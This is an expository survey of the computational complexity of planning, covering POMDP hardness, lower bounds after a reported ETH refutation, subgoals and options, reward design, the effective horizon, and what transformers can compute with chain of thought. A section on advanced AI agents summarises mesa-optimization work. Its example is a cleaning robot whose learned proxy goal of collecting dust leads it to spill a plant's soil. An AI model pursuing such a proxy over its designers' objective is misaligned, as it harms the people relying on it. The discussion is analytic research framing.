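Their proof starts with a formula game in which the agent can avoid all penalties exactly when the formula is true. They add a sensor that shows the full state half the time and otherwise gives the original signal. Once the agent sees the hidden clause, it may only have to make that clause true. But there is always some chance that the sensor never shows the full state. To be certain of avoiding a penalty, the agent must also play perfectly in that case, which is as hard as the original game.

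In about one run in a billion, a sensor that shows the state half the time reveals nothing in 30 observations. The proof therefore guarantees only a tiny difference in value between true and false formulas, which a planner that accepts a small error can ignore. Such a sensor also has γ and ρ of at least 1/2, so both quasipolynomial algorithms apply to the problems that Bovy and colleagues use to show that exact planning is hard.

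Exact planning falls in a lower complexity class if each observation either reveals the state or shows nothing. Between reveals the agent learns nothing new, so it can follow a fixed list of actions that depends only on the last revealed state and when it was revealed. With 1,000 states and 100 steps, a complete policy needs about five million entries, which is short enough to serve as a certificate. Bovy and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. It remains hard because the agent may see nothing for the whole run, and it then has to set the variables of a formula without observing the state.

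The table compares exact and approximate planning over a finite horizon when the input lists every state.

| What the agent sees at each step | Exact planning | Planning with a fixed additive error |
|---|---|---|
| The full state | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| The state half the time, otherwise nothing | NP-complete | Quasipolynomial time |
| The state half the time, otherwise another signal | PSPACE-complete | Quasipolynomial time |
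| Nothing | NP-complete | Not in polynomial time unless P = NP |
| Any kind of signal | PSPACE-complete | Not in polynomial time unless P = PSPACE |

### A lower bound that lost its assumption

Golowich and colleagues also argued that a much faster algorithm for observable POMDPs is unlikely to exist. Their argument assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time.

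The reduction turns a 3-SAT formula into many rounds of the hidden-clause game, played with a sensor that shows the full state half the time and a random state otherwise. With 200 variables, the agent sets ten variables per step, so a round takes 20 steps. In most rounds the sensor reveals the clause. About once in a million rounds, all 20 observations are random, and the agent has to set every variable without information about the clause. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the agent then fails with probability at least 1/m, where m is the number of clauses. The agent gets its reward only if it never fails. After about 8 × 10¹⁵ rounds, an agent with a satisfying assignment gets a reward of 1, but if no such assignment exists, the agent's chance of success is at most 1/2.

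The number of rounds determines the size K of the planning problem. For this sensor and n variables, ignoring constants, K is about

$$n^7 e^{\sqrt{2n}}$$

Log K grows roughly as √n, so K^(log K) = e^((log K)²) grows exponentially with n. A planner whose exponent grew more slowly than log K would solve 3-SAT faster than ETH allows.

OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted ETH in October 2026. Anthropic's internal model found its core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Computational Complexity gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for n variables and m clauses as

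$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{\,O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The algorithm even counts the satisfying assignments. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of the method with a small example. The formula "(x or y) and (y or z)" has five satisfying assignments, and its clauses share the variable y. The method replaces y in the second clause with a blend, (1 − T) × y + T × z, where T is an adjustable number. At T = 1, the second clause mentions only z, so the formula splits into two independent parts with 3 and 1 solutions, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total for other values of T follows the line 5 − 2T, so its value and slope at T = 1 are enough to recover the count at T = 0, which gives the original formula. Larger formulas need curves instead of lines, and the main task is finding values of T at which the formula nearly splits.

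Szeider calculated that the version with the running time above is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. Dias and Lima asked how large a formula must be before the proven running time falls below 2ⁿ. If the constant hidden in the exponent were only 3, the formula would need about 10¹²⁶ variables. When they extracted the constants from the proof, they found that a formula with a bounded number of clauses per variable would need so many variables and clauses that writing their number in binary takes more than a billion digits.

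The refutation removes the support for the planning bound but does not provide a faster planner, because the reduction translates 3-SAT into planning, not planning into 3-SAT. The bound may still be true, as Fortnow notes of ETH's implications in general. He adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

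A slightly weaker assumption preserves most of the bound. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. The paper shows that this hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above 0. The new algorithms are consistent with this claim, because √(log n) grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

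The consequence for planning is an inference from the 2022 reduction, not a theorem in either paper. Suppose a planner for the half-right sensor ran in time

$$K^{(\log K)^{1-\delta}} = e^{(\log K)^{2-\delta}}$$

for some fixed δ between 0 and 1. Since log K grows like √n, this planner would solve 3-SAT in time e^(O(n^(1−δ/2))), which the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out. Under that hypothesis, the exponent in the 2022 algorithm can't be reduced from log K to any smaller power of log K, such as its square root. Smaller savings, such as dividing the exponent by log log K, are no longer excluded.

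A polynomial-time planner would be much more surprising than a refutation of ETH, because it would solve 3-SAT in 2^(O(√n)) time. For a formula with 10,000 variables, a planner that took K³ steps would need about 2⁸⁹⁰ steps, ignoring constants, instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Polynomial-time planning with this sensor therefore remains unlikely even if the Satisfiability Hypothesis also turns out to be false, as long as 3-SAT needs more than 2^(O(√n)) time.

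Other researchers are looking for different foundations. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers several former ETH bounds for problems about graphs and sets from the assumption that it is hard to find k mutually connected points in a network. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues that the refutations show why lower bounds that need no hypothesis matter, but notes that current techniques are far from proving them for general models of computation.

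Most of the main results about planning do not assume ETH. These include the PSPACE- and EXPTIME-completeness results, the undecidability of planning without a fixed horizon, and the lower bounds on simulator queries.

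## What subgoals and their stored values save, and what they cost

A planner with ten choices at each step has 10³⁰ sequences to consider if the goal is 30 steps away. If it already knows five subgoals, spaced six steps apart and ending with the goal itself, it can search for them one at a time. Each search covers a million sequences, so the total is about five million. Richard Korf analysed savings of this kind in *Planning as Search* (1987).

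When subgoals split a plan into six-step stretches, doubling the plan's length only doubles the work. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* shows that planning at several levels of detail can reduce an exponential search to a linear one, but only under assumptions that would be "difficult to guarantee in general".

The spacing of subgoals matters because the longest stretch between them accounts for nearly all the search. If four stretches are three steps long and the fifth is 18, the planner has to consider about 10¹⁸ sequences.

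The subgoals also have to lie on a route that works. If each of the four intermediate subgoals independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all four do is only 66%. A planner that heads for a bad subgoal may search the next million sequences and find nothing, and the failed search doesn't show which subgoal was bad.

The arithmetic also holds only if the planner can reach the subgoals in the given order and never has to undo one. In the binary counter described earlier, action i makes fact i true and all lower-numbered facts false, and the goal is to make every fact true. If the planner takes the facts in the order 1, 2, 3, it must undo fact 1 to achieve fact 2, then undo both to achieve fact 3. It never undoes a finished subgoal in the order 3, 2, 1, but fact 3 alone takes four of the seven steps. With 60 facts, the first subgoal still takes slightly more than half of an enormously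 long plan.

Korf (1985) gives the 2 × 2 × 2 version of Rubik's Cube as another example. Its solved state divides naturally into subgoals, but every method known at the time had to undo some that it had already achieved. To address this, Korf searched for macro-operators, fixed sequences of moves that a planner stores and uses as single steps.

### A key of uncertain worth

Subgoals are less reliable when part of the state is hidden. Suppose the door in the robot's corridor may already be unlocked, and the robot can find out only by reaching cell 4. As before, each successful move the robot still needs multiplies the value by 0.75. With the key, being in cell 2 is worth 0.56 whether or not the door is locked. Without the key, it is worth 0.32 if the robot knows the door is locked and 0.56 if it knows the door is unlocked. Holding the key therefore adds about 0.25 if the door is known to be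 locked and nothing if it is known to be unlocked.

The robot may not know whether the door is locked. Fetching the key first is worth 0.32 in either case. Trying the door first is worth 0.56 if it is unlocked but only 0.10 if it is locked, because the robot then needs eight successful moves in total. It should therefore try the door first if the door is more than 47% likely to be unlocked. No single stored value for the key can produce this behaviour. The robot needs a value for each belief, and each new observation may change which subgoal it should pursue.

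A conditional subgoal can sometimes solve the problem. If a light shows whether the door is locked, the robot can store the rule "fetch the key if the light is red". With thirty such doors, this one rule covers all of the about one billion combinations of lights.

This doesn't work in every POMDP. A short list of conditional subgoals, with a quick search for each, would be a policy that an agent could store and run. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* showed that, under a widely believed assumption, some POMDPs have no optimal policy of that kind.

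### Finding the best subgoals is harder than planning

Someone has to choose the subgoals even when the agent sees the full state. The usual formal tool is an option, a stored policy with rules about where it can start and when it stops. A planner can treat an option as a single action.

In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (2018), Jinnai, Abel and colleagues studied options that lead from one particular state to another. They measured planning time in rounds of value iteration, which starts from a rough guess at every state's value and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to all states. If each move has a certain outcome and only the goal gives a reward, correct values spread outwards from the goal by one step per round, and an option lets them spread further in a single round.

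"Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time" proves that finding the smallest set of options that lets value iteration finish within a given number of rounds is NP-hard, even if every move has a certain outcome. The proof translates the set-cover problem, which asks whether k of the given sets together contain every element, into this one. In the paper's example, the elements are the numbers 1 to 5 and the sets are {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}. Each number becomes a state three moves from the goal. The first move picks a set that contains the number, and two more moves lead from that set to the goal.

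Without options, value iteration needs three rounds. An option that leads from a set straight to the goal puts every number in that set within two moves of the goal. So k options are enough to finish in two rounds exactly when k sets together contain all the numbers.

Unless P = NP, choosing the best options for an MDP given as a table is harder than solving the MDP, which takes polynomial time. Jinnai and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms that find reasonably good options, but report that even these take more computation than solving the MDP. If each move has a certain outcome, the algorithm finds a set at most about log n times larger than necessary, where n is the size of the problem, and no polynomial-time algorithm can do much better unless P = NP. If outcomes are random, polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee little improvement over including every option, unless every problem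 in NP has a quasipolynomial-time algorithm.

These results don't count the computation needed to work out what each option does, so they understate how much computation options require. A long search for subgoals could still be worthwhile if the agent used them for many tasks, but choosing the best options for a range of tasks is also NP-hard.

Simple rules for choosing options can work well. In an 11 × 11 grid divided into four rooms, Jinnai and colleagues found that the best options started near bottlenecks, the states that many shortest routes pass through. Options based on bottlenecks performed almost as well, especially when there were few options.

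Options also add to the choices at each decision. Adding five options to ten ordinary actions gives the planner 15 choices. Fifteen choices over 26 decisions allow about 4 × 10³⁰ sequences, more than the 10³⁰ allowed by ten choices over 30 steps. The options therefore have to shorten the 30-step plan to 25 decisions before they reduce the work of an exhaustive search. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) accounts for this by favouring small sets of options that achieve a high reward in few decisions. In a version of the four-room grid, its algorithm found options that led to the entrances of rooms. Planning with them took as much computation as planning with two hand-designed options.

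### Rooms that repeat

Subgoals save more when the same subproblem recurs. *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Precup and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that collects rubbish in a building whose rooms come in a few types. The planner solves each type once and reuses the solution in every room of that type.

To plan inside a room, it needs to know how much it is worth to leave by each door. Wen and colleagues call a list of assumed values, one for each exit, an exit profile. For each profile, the planner computes and stores the best policy inside the room. It then plans a route through the building by considering only the exits, with each stored policy as a single action. This takes on the order of

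$$X\,(K M^2 A + E^2)\,M \quad\text{operations instead of}\quad S^2 A M$$

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, K is the number of room types, M is the number of states in the largest room including its exits, E is the total number of exit states, and X is the largest number of profiles for any type.

Suppose there are four actions and 1,000 rooms of five types, each room with 20 positions and two exits. With two profiles per type, the number of operations falls from about 35 billion to 176 million, a factor of 200. With ten exits per room and ten profiles per type, there are 10,000 exit states, and the number of operations falls by a factor of only 1.6.

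Two profiles are enough in the first example only if each policy leaves a room by a predictable exit. Each profile then makes one door attractive, and Wen and colleagues proved that the resulting plan is optimal. If chance can affect which door it leaves by, the robot may need policies for many combinations of door values. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 with 2,000 exit states and a total reward of up to 100, Wen and colleagues' general method must divide each door's value into about 400,000 levels, which gives 160 billion combinations for two doors.

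The agent also has to know in advance how the world divides into rooms and which rooms are alike. The result shows how much a good set of subgoals can save, but not how to find one.

### Rewards for agents that can't look far ahead

Stored values can make up for a short search by estimating the reward beyond it. Another approach is to change the rewards the agent gets along the way. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, using a simulated bird in three dead-end corridors of three cells each. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, but the bird plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm is further away than that, every action looks equally good and the bird moves at random.

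Sorg and colleagues added a reward for novelty, equal to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. For each planning depth, they searched for the best weights on eating and novelty, then tested the birds over 200 trials of 200,000 steps. The added reward made no difference to a bird that didn't look ahead, because it ignored rewards. It also made no difference to a bird that looked at least eight steps ahead, because it could always find the worm. At depths in between, the added reward helped a lot, and in some cases the bird did at least as well as one that looked two steps further but was rewarded only for eating.

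In three other experiments, the agent could plan any number of steps ahead but represented its world incorrectly. In the first, it couldn't see the worm until reaching it; in the second, it couldn't tell two dark cells apart; and in the third, it didn't account for how the wind from a fan depended on the worm's location. The table gives the average number of worms eaten per step. The reference agent for the hidden worm tracks a belief about where the worm is, and the other two reference agents take the best route around the dark cells and the fan, respectively.

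| World | Moves at random | Rewarded only for eating | Tuned rewards | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 0.0060 | 0.000009 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark cells | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Fan | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

In the world with the hidden worm, an agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. The best reward function weighted novelty at 0.989 and eating at 0.147, although the designer cared only about eating. In the other two worlds, the tuned rewards included a penalty for entering places where the agent's predictions had often been wrong. Rewards tuned for the dark cells also worked well with the fan, where the agent ate 0.0782 worms per step.

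These worlds have at most a few dozen states, and Sorg and colleagues found the weights by running many agents with different rewards. That is harder in a world too large to simulate many times. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) introduces a method that adjusts the reward gradually while the agent is running.

### Values at the end of a search, or rewards along the way

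In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011), they compared designed rewards with values stored for the states at the end of a search. They proved that rewards can do anything such values can. If L(s) is the stored value of state s, the designer can add γL(s′) − L(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over two moves, the additions come to

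$$[\gamma L(s_1) - L(s_0)] + \gamma\,[\gamma L(s_2) - L(s_1)] = \gamma^2 L(s_2) - L(s_0)$$

The value of the middle state cancels out, and the value of the starting state is the same for every plan. The value of the final state remains, discounted as it would be at the end of a search, so the agent ranks its plans as it would with stored values.

Two routes may start and end in the same states but pass through different states in between. Rewards can favour one of these routes over the other, but stored values for the final states can't.

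This flexibility helps only when the search makes errors. If the search is exact, correct values at the end of it already lead to the best action. Suppose two actions are each worth 0.5, and each simulated try returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the planner averages two tries per action and takes the higher average, its estimate of the best action's value is 0.69 on average, although the true value is 0.5. Errors like this occur at every level of a sparse-sampling tree.

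Sorg and colleagues tested both approaches in random mazes of 5 × 5 cells with eight pits. Falling into a pit sent the agent back to the start, and one move in five went sideways. With sparse sampling that tried each action twice, agents with designed rewards learned to behave almost optimally at every search depth from one to four steps. Agents that learned values for the end of the search did worse.

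Agents given the exact optimal values did better looking one step ahead than three. When the stored values are exact, looking further ahead adds sampling errors and has no existing errors to correct. The same pattern appeared with UCT, the search method that simulates one path at a time, in mazes where every move succeeded.

The designed rewards were a table with a separate number for every combination of state, action and next state. Such a table is practical for 25 cells, but in a large world it would take up more space than the policy it was meant to improve. The experiments don't show whether more compact rewards would have the same advantage.

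### People who plan one step and then rely on memory

*Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people combine a short search with cached values. Thirty students made two choices in a row, each between two images. Every choice led to one outcome 70% of the time and to another 30%, and after the second choice the student arrived at one of four final images. Only one of the four held a reward, which moved after about five rounds. Half the students had two seconds for each response and the other half had 0.7 seconds.

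The task separates three strategies by what a person does after a win. A full planner works out which first choice is most likely to lead back to the winning image. Someone who plans one step looks ahead only to the second choice and uses a stored value for it. Someone who doesn't plan repeats the choice that came before the reward.

| Outcomes of the two choices before a win | Full planning | One step, then stored values | Stored values only |
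|---|---|---|---|
| Common, common | Repeat first choice | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common, rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, common | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

In both groups, a mixture of full planning and one-step planning explained the first choices best, and adding the no-planning strategy did not improve the fit. The group with 0.7 seconds relied significantly more on one-step planning. This difference was clear in choices after a win (p = 0.034) but not after a loss (p = 0.9).

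The experiment supports the idea that people search a few steps ahead and then rely on stored values, and that they search less when they are in a hurry. But each group had only 15 people, and full planning meant looking just two steps ahead, so the experiment can't show how people handle a task with thirty steps or how they choose which intermediate states to store values for. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) addresses which branches a planner should explore and when it should stop.

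Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, considered a different way to combine habit and planning, in which habit selects a goal and planning works out how to reach it. Keramati and colleagues argue that this can't explain their results, because a person who kept aiming for the same goal would repeat the first choice after every win. But their task had no long sequence of subgoals, so habit might still select goals in longer tasks.

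### How far ahead an agent really has to look

In the worst case, the computation needed for planning grows exponentially with the horizon, but some tasks with long horizons are easy. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, looked for a measure they could use to identify the easy ones. They built complete tables for 155 deterministic tasks taken from Atari games, other video games and grid puzzles. The tasks had up to tens of millions of states and horizons of 10 to 200 steps. They then trained PPO and DQN, two widely used algorithms that train neural networks by trial and error, for five million steps on each task.

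For every action, they also calculated the average total reward an agent would get if it took that action and then moved at random. In 104 of the 155 tasks, always choosing the action with the highest average was optimal. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51.

The effective horizon extends this idea to tasks that also need some search. At each step, a simple algorithm tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m random continuations, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average. Its total number of steps is

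$$T^2 A^{k}\, m = T^2 A^{\,k + \log_A m}$$

where T is the horizon and A is the number of actions. The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A m that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. With three actions, one step of exhaustive search and 243 random continuations add up to an effective horizon of 6.

A long delay before the reward doesn't necessarily make the effective horizon long. In one example, the agent chooses between two actions at each step and earns 1 for every correct action before its first mistake, but receives the total only at the end. A correct first action followed by random ones earns about 2 on average, while a wrong first action earns nothing, so a few random continuations are enough to tell them apart. If only one complete sequence gives any reward, random continuations almost never find it, and the effective horizon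 is about as long as the full one.

For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. This gives an upper bound of about 180 million steps, compared with 10²⁵ in the worst case. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

Across the tasks that PPO solved, the rank correlation between this bound and the number of steps PPO needed was 0.81. It was 0.69 for the best earlier bound and 0.24 for the worst-case formula. In 86% of tasks, the effective horizon also correctly predicted whether PPO would find an optimal policy.

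It predicted the effects of changing the rewards less well. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the grid puzzles with added rewards of the form γL(s′) − L(s). The correlation between the predicted and actual change in learning time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. An earlier measure, based on how many steps of future reward an agent has to consider, had correlations of 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for DQN.

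These results suggest that very crude estimates at the end of a short search are often good enough, since the estimates came from random play, which is about as far from good play as possible. But the tasks themselves involved no chance, and calculating the effective horizon requires a full table of the world. The effective horizon also doesn't account for generalisation, the use of experience in one state to act well in a similar one, so we can learn little from it about agents that store one compact formula for a huge number of states.

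### Errors that build up over long horizons

Stored values must also be learned, which gets harder as the horizon grows. A common method is to adjust each state's value to match the next reward plus the stored value of the following state, so any error in the following state's value carries over. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether more data solves this problem. They used four difficult simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves blocks or solves button puzzles, or a humanoid walks through a giant maze. The agents learned only from recorded behaviour, with up to a billion steps per task, a thousand times more than usual.

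None of the four standard methods tested solved every task, and all failed completely on a task with eight blocks. Several stopped improving well before reaching a high success rate. A neural network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but still failed with eight blocks. The same methods could solve versions with fewer objects, so the recorded behaviour was probably not the obstacle.

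Park and colleagues used a combination lock to isolate the effect of the horizon. The lock is a row of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They compared a method that updates each value from the next state with one that adds up 64 steps of reward before using a stored value. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step method's performance fell faster.

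In the longest lock, information from the goal has to pass through about 4,096 one-step updates to reach the start, but only 64 updates if each spans 64 steps. If every update added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the errors would total about 41 with one-step updates and 0.64 with 64-step updates.

Summing rewards over several steps also helped on the robot tasks. The best method overall, Park and colleagues' SHARSA, shortens the horizon for both the values and the policy. It belongs to a family of methods that choose subgoals by generating several candidates and keeping the one with the highest estimated value.

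Park and colleagues deliberately simplified the experiments by giving the agents exact positions instead of camera images and removing goals that might be unlike anything in the data. They also didn't test agents that learn a model of the world and plan with it, so the experiments don't show how much a short search when acting would have made up for the errors in the stored values.

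## What the results imply for advanced AI agents

An AI agent on a project that takes weeks can't follow every possible plan to its end before each action. One argument concludes that, as tasks get longer, agents will rely more and more on stored values for subgoals. It has five premises:

1. The agent's final goal lies many steps ahead.
2. Working out each action from the final goal takes more computation than the agent has.
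3. The agent can't avoid that computation by storing a complete policy.
4. Faster computers don't extend exact look-ahead far enough to remove the problem.
5. Stored estimates of how good subgoals are can replace the look-ahead that the agent can't afford.

Yudkowsky (2007) makes parts of this argument in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. He starts with an idealised agent that considers every complete sequence of actions and weights the utility of each outcome by its probability. This agent doesn't use subgoals, but the number of sequences it must consider grows exponentially with their length. If a state usually leads to a desired outcome, however that state came about, an agent can save work by treating the state as valuable and looking for a way to reach it. He calls this instrumental value "purely an aid to the efficient computation of plans".

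*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) applies a related idea to trained AI systems. Training searches for a model that scores well on the designers' objective. The resulting model may also search for plans, using an objective of its own that can differ from the designers'. For example, a robot rewarded in training for clean floors might aim to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner. Pursuing that aim would usually clean the floors, but it could also lead the robot to spill the soil from a potted plant so that it could vacuum it up.

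Such a substitute objective, or proxy, saves the robot from having to infer each time it acts that collecting dust leads to clean floors, because training has in effect already established this. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that "there might be pressure towards proxy alignment in complex training environments". They use "proxy alignment" to mean that pursuing the proxy also serves the designers' objective during training.

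Yudkowsky and Hubinger and colleagues both treat stored subgoal values as a way to save computation. Yudkowsky's agent works out these values itself and can drop them, while in Hubinger and colleagues' account, training fixes them before the agent acts.

### Where the theorems support the premises

Whether a distant final goal makes planning harder depends on the task. Discounting can make distant rewards negligible, and Laidlaw and colleagues found games in which a late reward didn't require a deep search.

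The theorems show that working out each action from the final goal can take too much computation. This is proved unconditionally for some worlds with compact descriptions, and it holds for some worlds with hidden states if P differs from PSPACE. It is false for a fully observed world small enough to list in a table. An agent that repairs a large program faces a problem between these extremes. It can't list all the program's possible states, and it may discover a fault only by running a test. But it can read the source code, so the lower bounds on simulator queries don't apply to it. No theorem shows whether a particular repair is one of the hard cases.

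Storing a complete policy can also fail, since under widely believed assumptions some worlds have no good policy that is short enough to store.

The theorems give the least support to the premise about subgoals. They show that exact planning can require too much computation, but not what an agent will use instead. It could store subgoal values, but it could also store rules for choosing actions, a list of moves to ignore, or an old plan to adapt. The corridor robot's best policy, for example, includes no value for the key. The case for storing subgoal values depends on how easily the agent can recognise a subgoal and how often it can reuse its estimated value.

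### How much depth more computation buys

Suppose each further step of look-ahead multiplies the work by b, the effective branching factor. A search to depth h then costs about b^h. If the agent gets c times as much computation, it can search Δ steps deeper, where

$$b^{h+\Delta} = c\,b^{h}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta = \frac{\log c}{\log b}$$

With b = 20, a million times more computation lets an agent look about 4.6 steps further ahead. The gain is the same at any depth, so an agent that looks 10 steps ahead could look about 15 ahead, and one that looks 100 steps ahead could look about 105. The premise about faster computers therefore looks sound for a fixed b.

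But b isn't fixed. The table shows how much it matters, for an agent that can examine 10¹⁵ sequences.

| Effective branching factor | Depth of search | Steps added by a million times more computation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 49.8 | 19.9 |
| 1.1 | 362 | 145 |

An agent that learns to ignore three-quarters of its 20 options at each step can plan nearly twice as many steps ahead with the same amount of computation. Planning that far while considering all 20 would take about ten trillion times as much computation.

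More accurate stored values can also substitute for deeper search. With a discount factor of 0.9, cutting their error by 38% lowers the error bound as much as searching 4.6 steps deeper, and it may be much easier than getting a million times more computation for the deeper search.

Planning improves most when the agent can exploit the problem's structure. If it can merge plans that lead to the same few states, as in backward induction, a million times more computation lets it plan a million times further ahead.

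So more capable agents may plan much further ahead even though extra computation adds so little to an exhaustive search, which is a good reason to doubt that planning ability will stall. These agents would probably still rely on stored knowledge, because knowing which 15 of 20 actions to ignore is itself a stored estimate, but their estimates would be better. This kind of improvement is impossible in some environments. In the tree with one rewarding leaf, an agent that has no information about where the reward is can't safely ignore either branch.

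### What a transformer can work out by reasoning

Most current AI agents use language models built on the transformer, a neural network that processes text in small units called tokens. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce the next token. It can also write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers.

The number of intermediate steps a transformer takes determines what kinds of problems it can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) reviews proofs that a transformer with no intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, the small class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates can count. Even deciding whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links is outside TC⁰, unless complexity classes that theorists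 believe to be different are equal.

Planning can be too hard for a transformer that answers immediately, even in a small world with nothing hidden. Finding the best policy for an MDP given as a table is P-complete. Unless TC⁰ equals P, such a transformer can't do this for every table, and on some it has to rely on estimates it learned in training.

Enough intermediate steps remove this limit. A logarithmic number of steps adds little, but with a linear number, a transformer can simulate any machine that has finitely many states and reads its input one symbol at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems in P.

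In the proof, each token the transformer writes represents one step of a Turing machine, a standard model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer has to find the symbol at the machine's current position on the tape. By averaging all the past moves, it can calculate that position divided by the number of steps so far, but this gives different values for the same position. Position 3 is 3/10 after ten steps and 3/20 after twenty. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore pair each fraction with one over the number of steps, here 1/10 or 1/20, and rescale the pair to a fixed length. This makes the two pairs identical, so the transformer can recognise the position and look up what the machine last wrote there.

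An ordinary computer can simulate a transformer's t reasoning steps on an input of length n in roughly t² + n² time, ignoring logarithmic factors. A transformer that takes polynomially many steps can therefore solve only problems in P.

No transformer can solve every instance of an EXPTIME-complete planning problem in a polynomial number of steps. If P differs from PSPACE, the same is true of exact planning with a hidden state. These limits apply to every program that runs in polynomial time, not just to transformers.

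The theorem doesn't rule out a transformer solving most of the instances it meets, or finding good approximate answers. A transformer could also reason for longer, since *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that one with no limit on its chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine. But the proof of that result shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. It also uses an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses information from earlier tokens.

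A polynomial number of steps can also take a very long time. With an input of 1,000 tokens, n³ steps at one token each would be a billion tokens, which would take almost four months to generate at 100 tokens a second.

A transformer's weights can hold information that would be hard to compute from scratch. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer can simulate any circuit with T gates in T reasoning steps, if T is polynomial in the input length. The circuit can differ for each input length and may have taken enormous effort to find. But a polynomial-size circuit can also reproduce anything a polynomial-size transformer computes in polynomially many steps. The limit on small circuits that Allender and colleagues found therefore applies to transformers too, and in some worlds even long reasoning and extensive training would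 not be enough.

### Long tasks without any planning

Language models can fail at long tasks for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of planning. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by giving the models the plan, which left them nothing to decide. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn it got one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total.

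If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it succeeds with probability s on tasks of length

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% gives it the same chance on a 693-step task, so a small improvement in per-step accuracy can make a large difference on long tasks.

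Accuracy fell as the turns went on, however. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step, but when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues then edited the record of earlier answers. The more mistakes they inserted, the worse the models did on later turns, and larger models were no less susceptible. The inserted mistakes did not have this effect on Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering.

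Another test measured how many steps each model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. The largest models that answered directly couldn't handle more than six steps. A sum is easier than most long computations because a model can add parts of it independently, so these results don't apply directly to practical work.

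In a later experiment, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that agents performed worse when they could see less of the record. This suggests that the number of steps, and not just the length of the text, makes long tasks difficult. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on such tasks, concludes that no theory yet predicts how quickly performance declines.

### Tests that do require planning

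The best language models now match specialised planning programs on some formal problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp created 360 new tasks in eight domains, including stacking blocks, pushing boxes and delivering goods (*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, 2025). The rules were fully specified, nothing was hidden, and any valid plan counted. A separate program checked every plan. In a second version, random strings replaced all meaningful names, so the models couldn't guess what an action did from its name.

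| Planner | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (specialised planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (specialised planner) | 227 | 227 |
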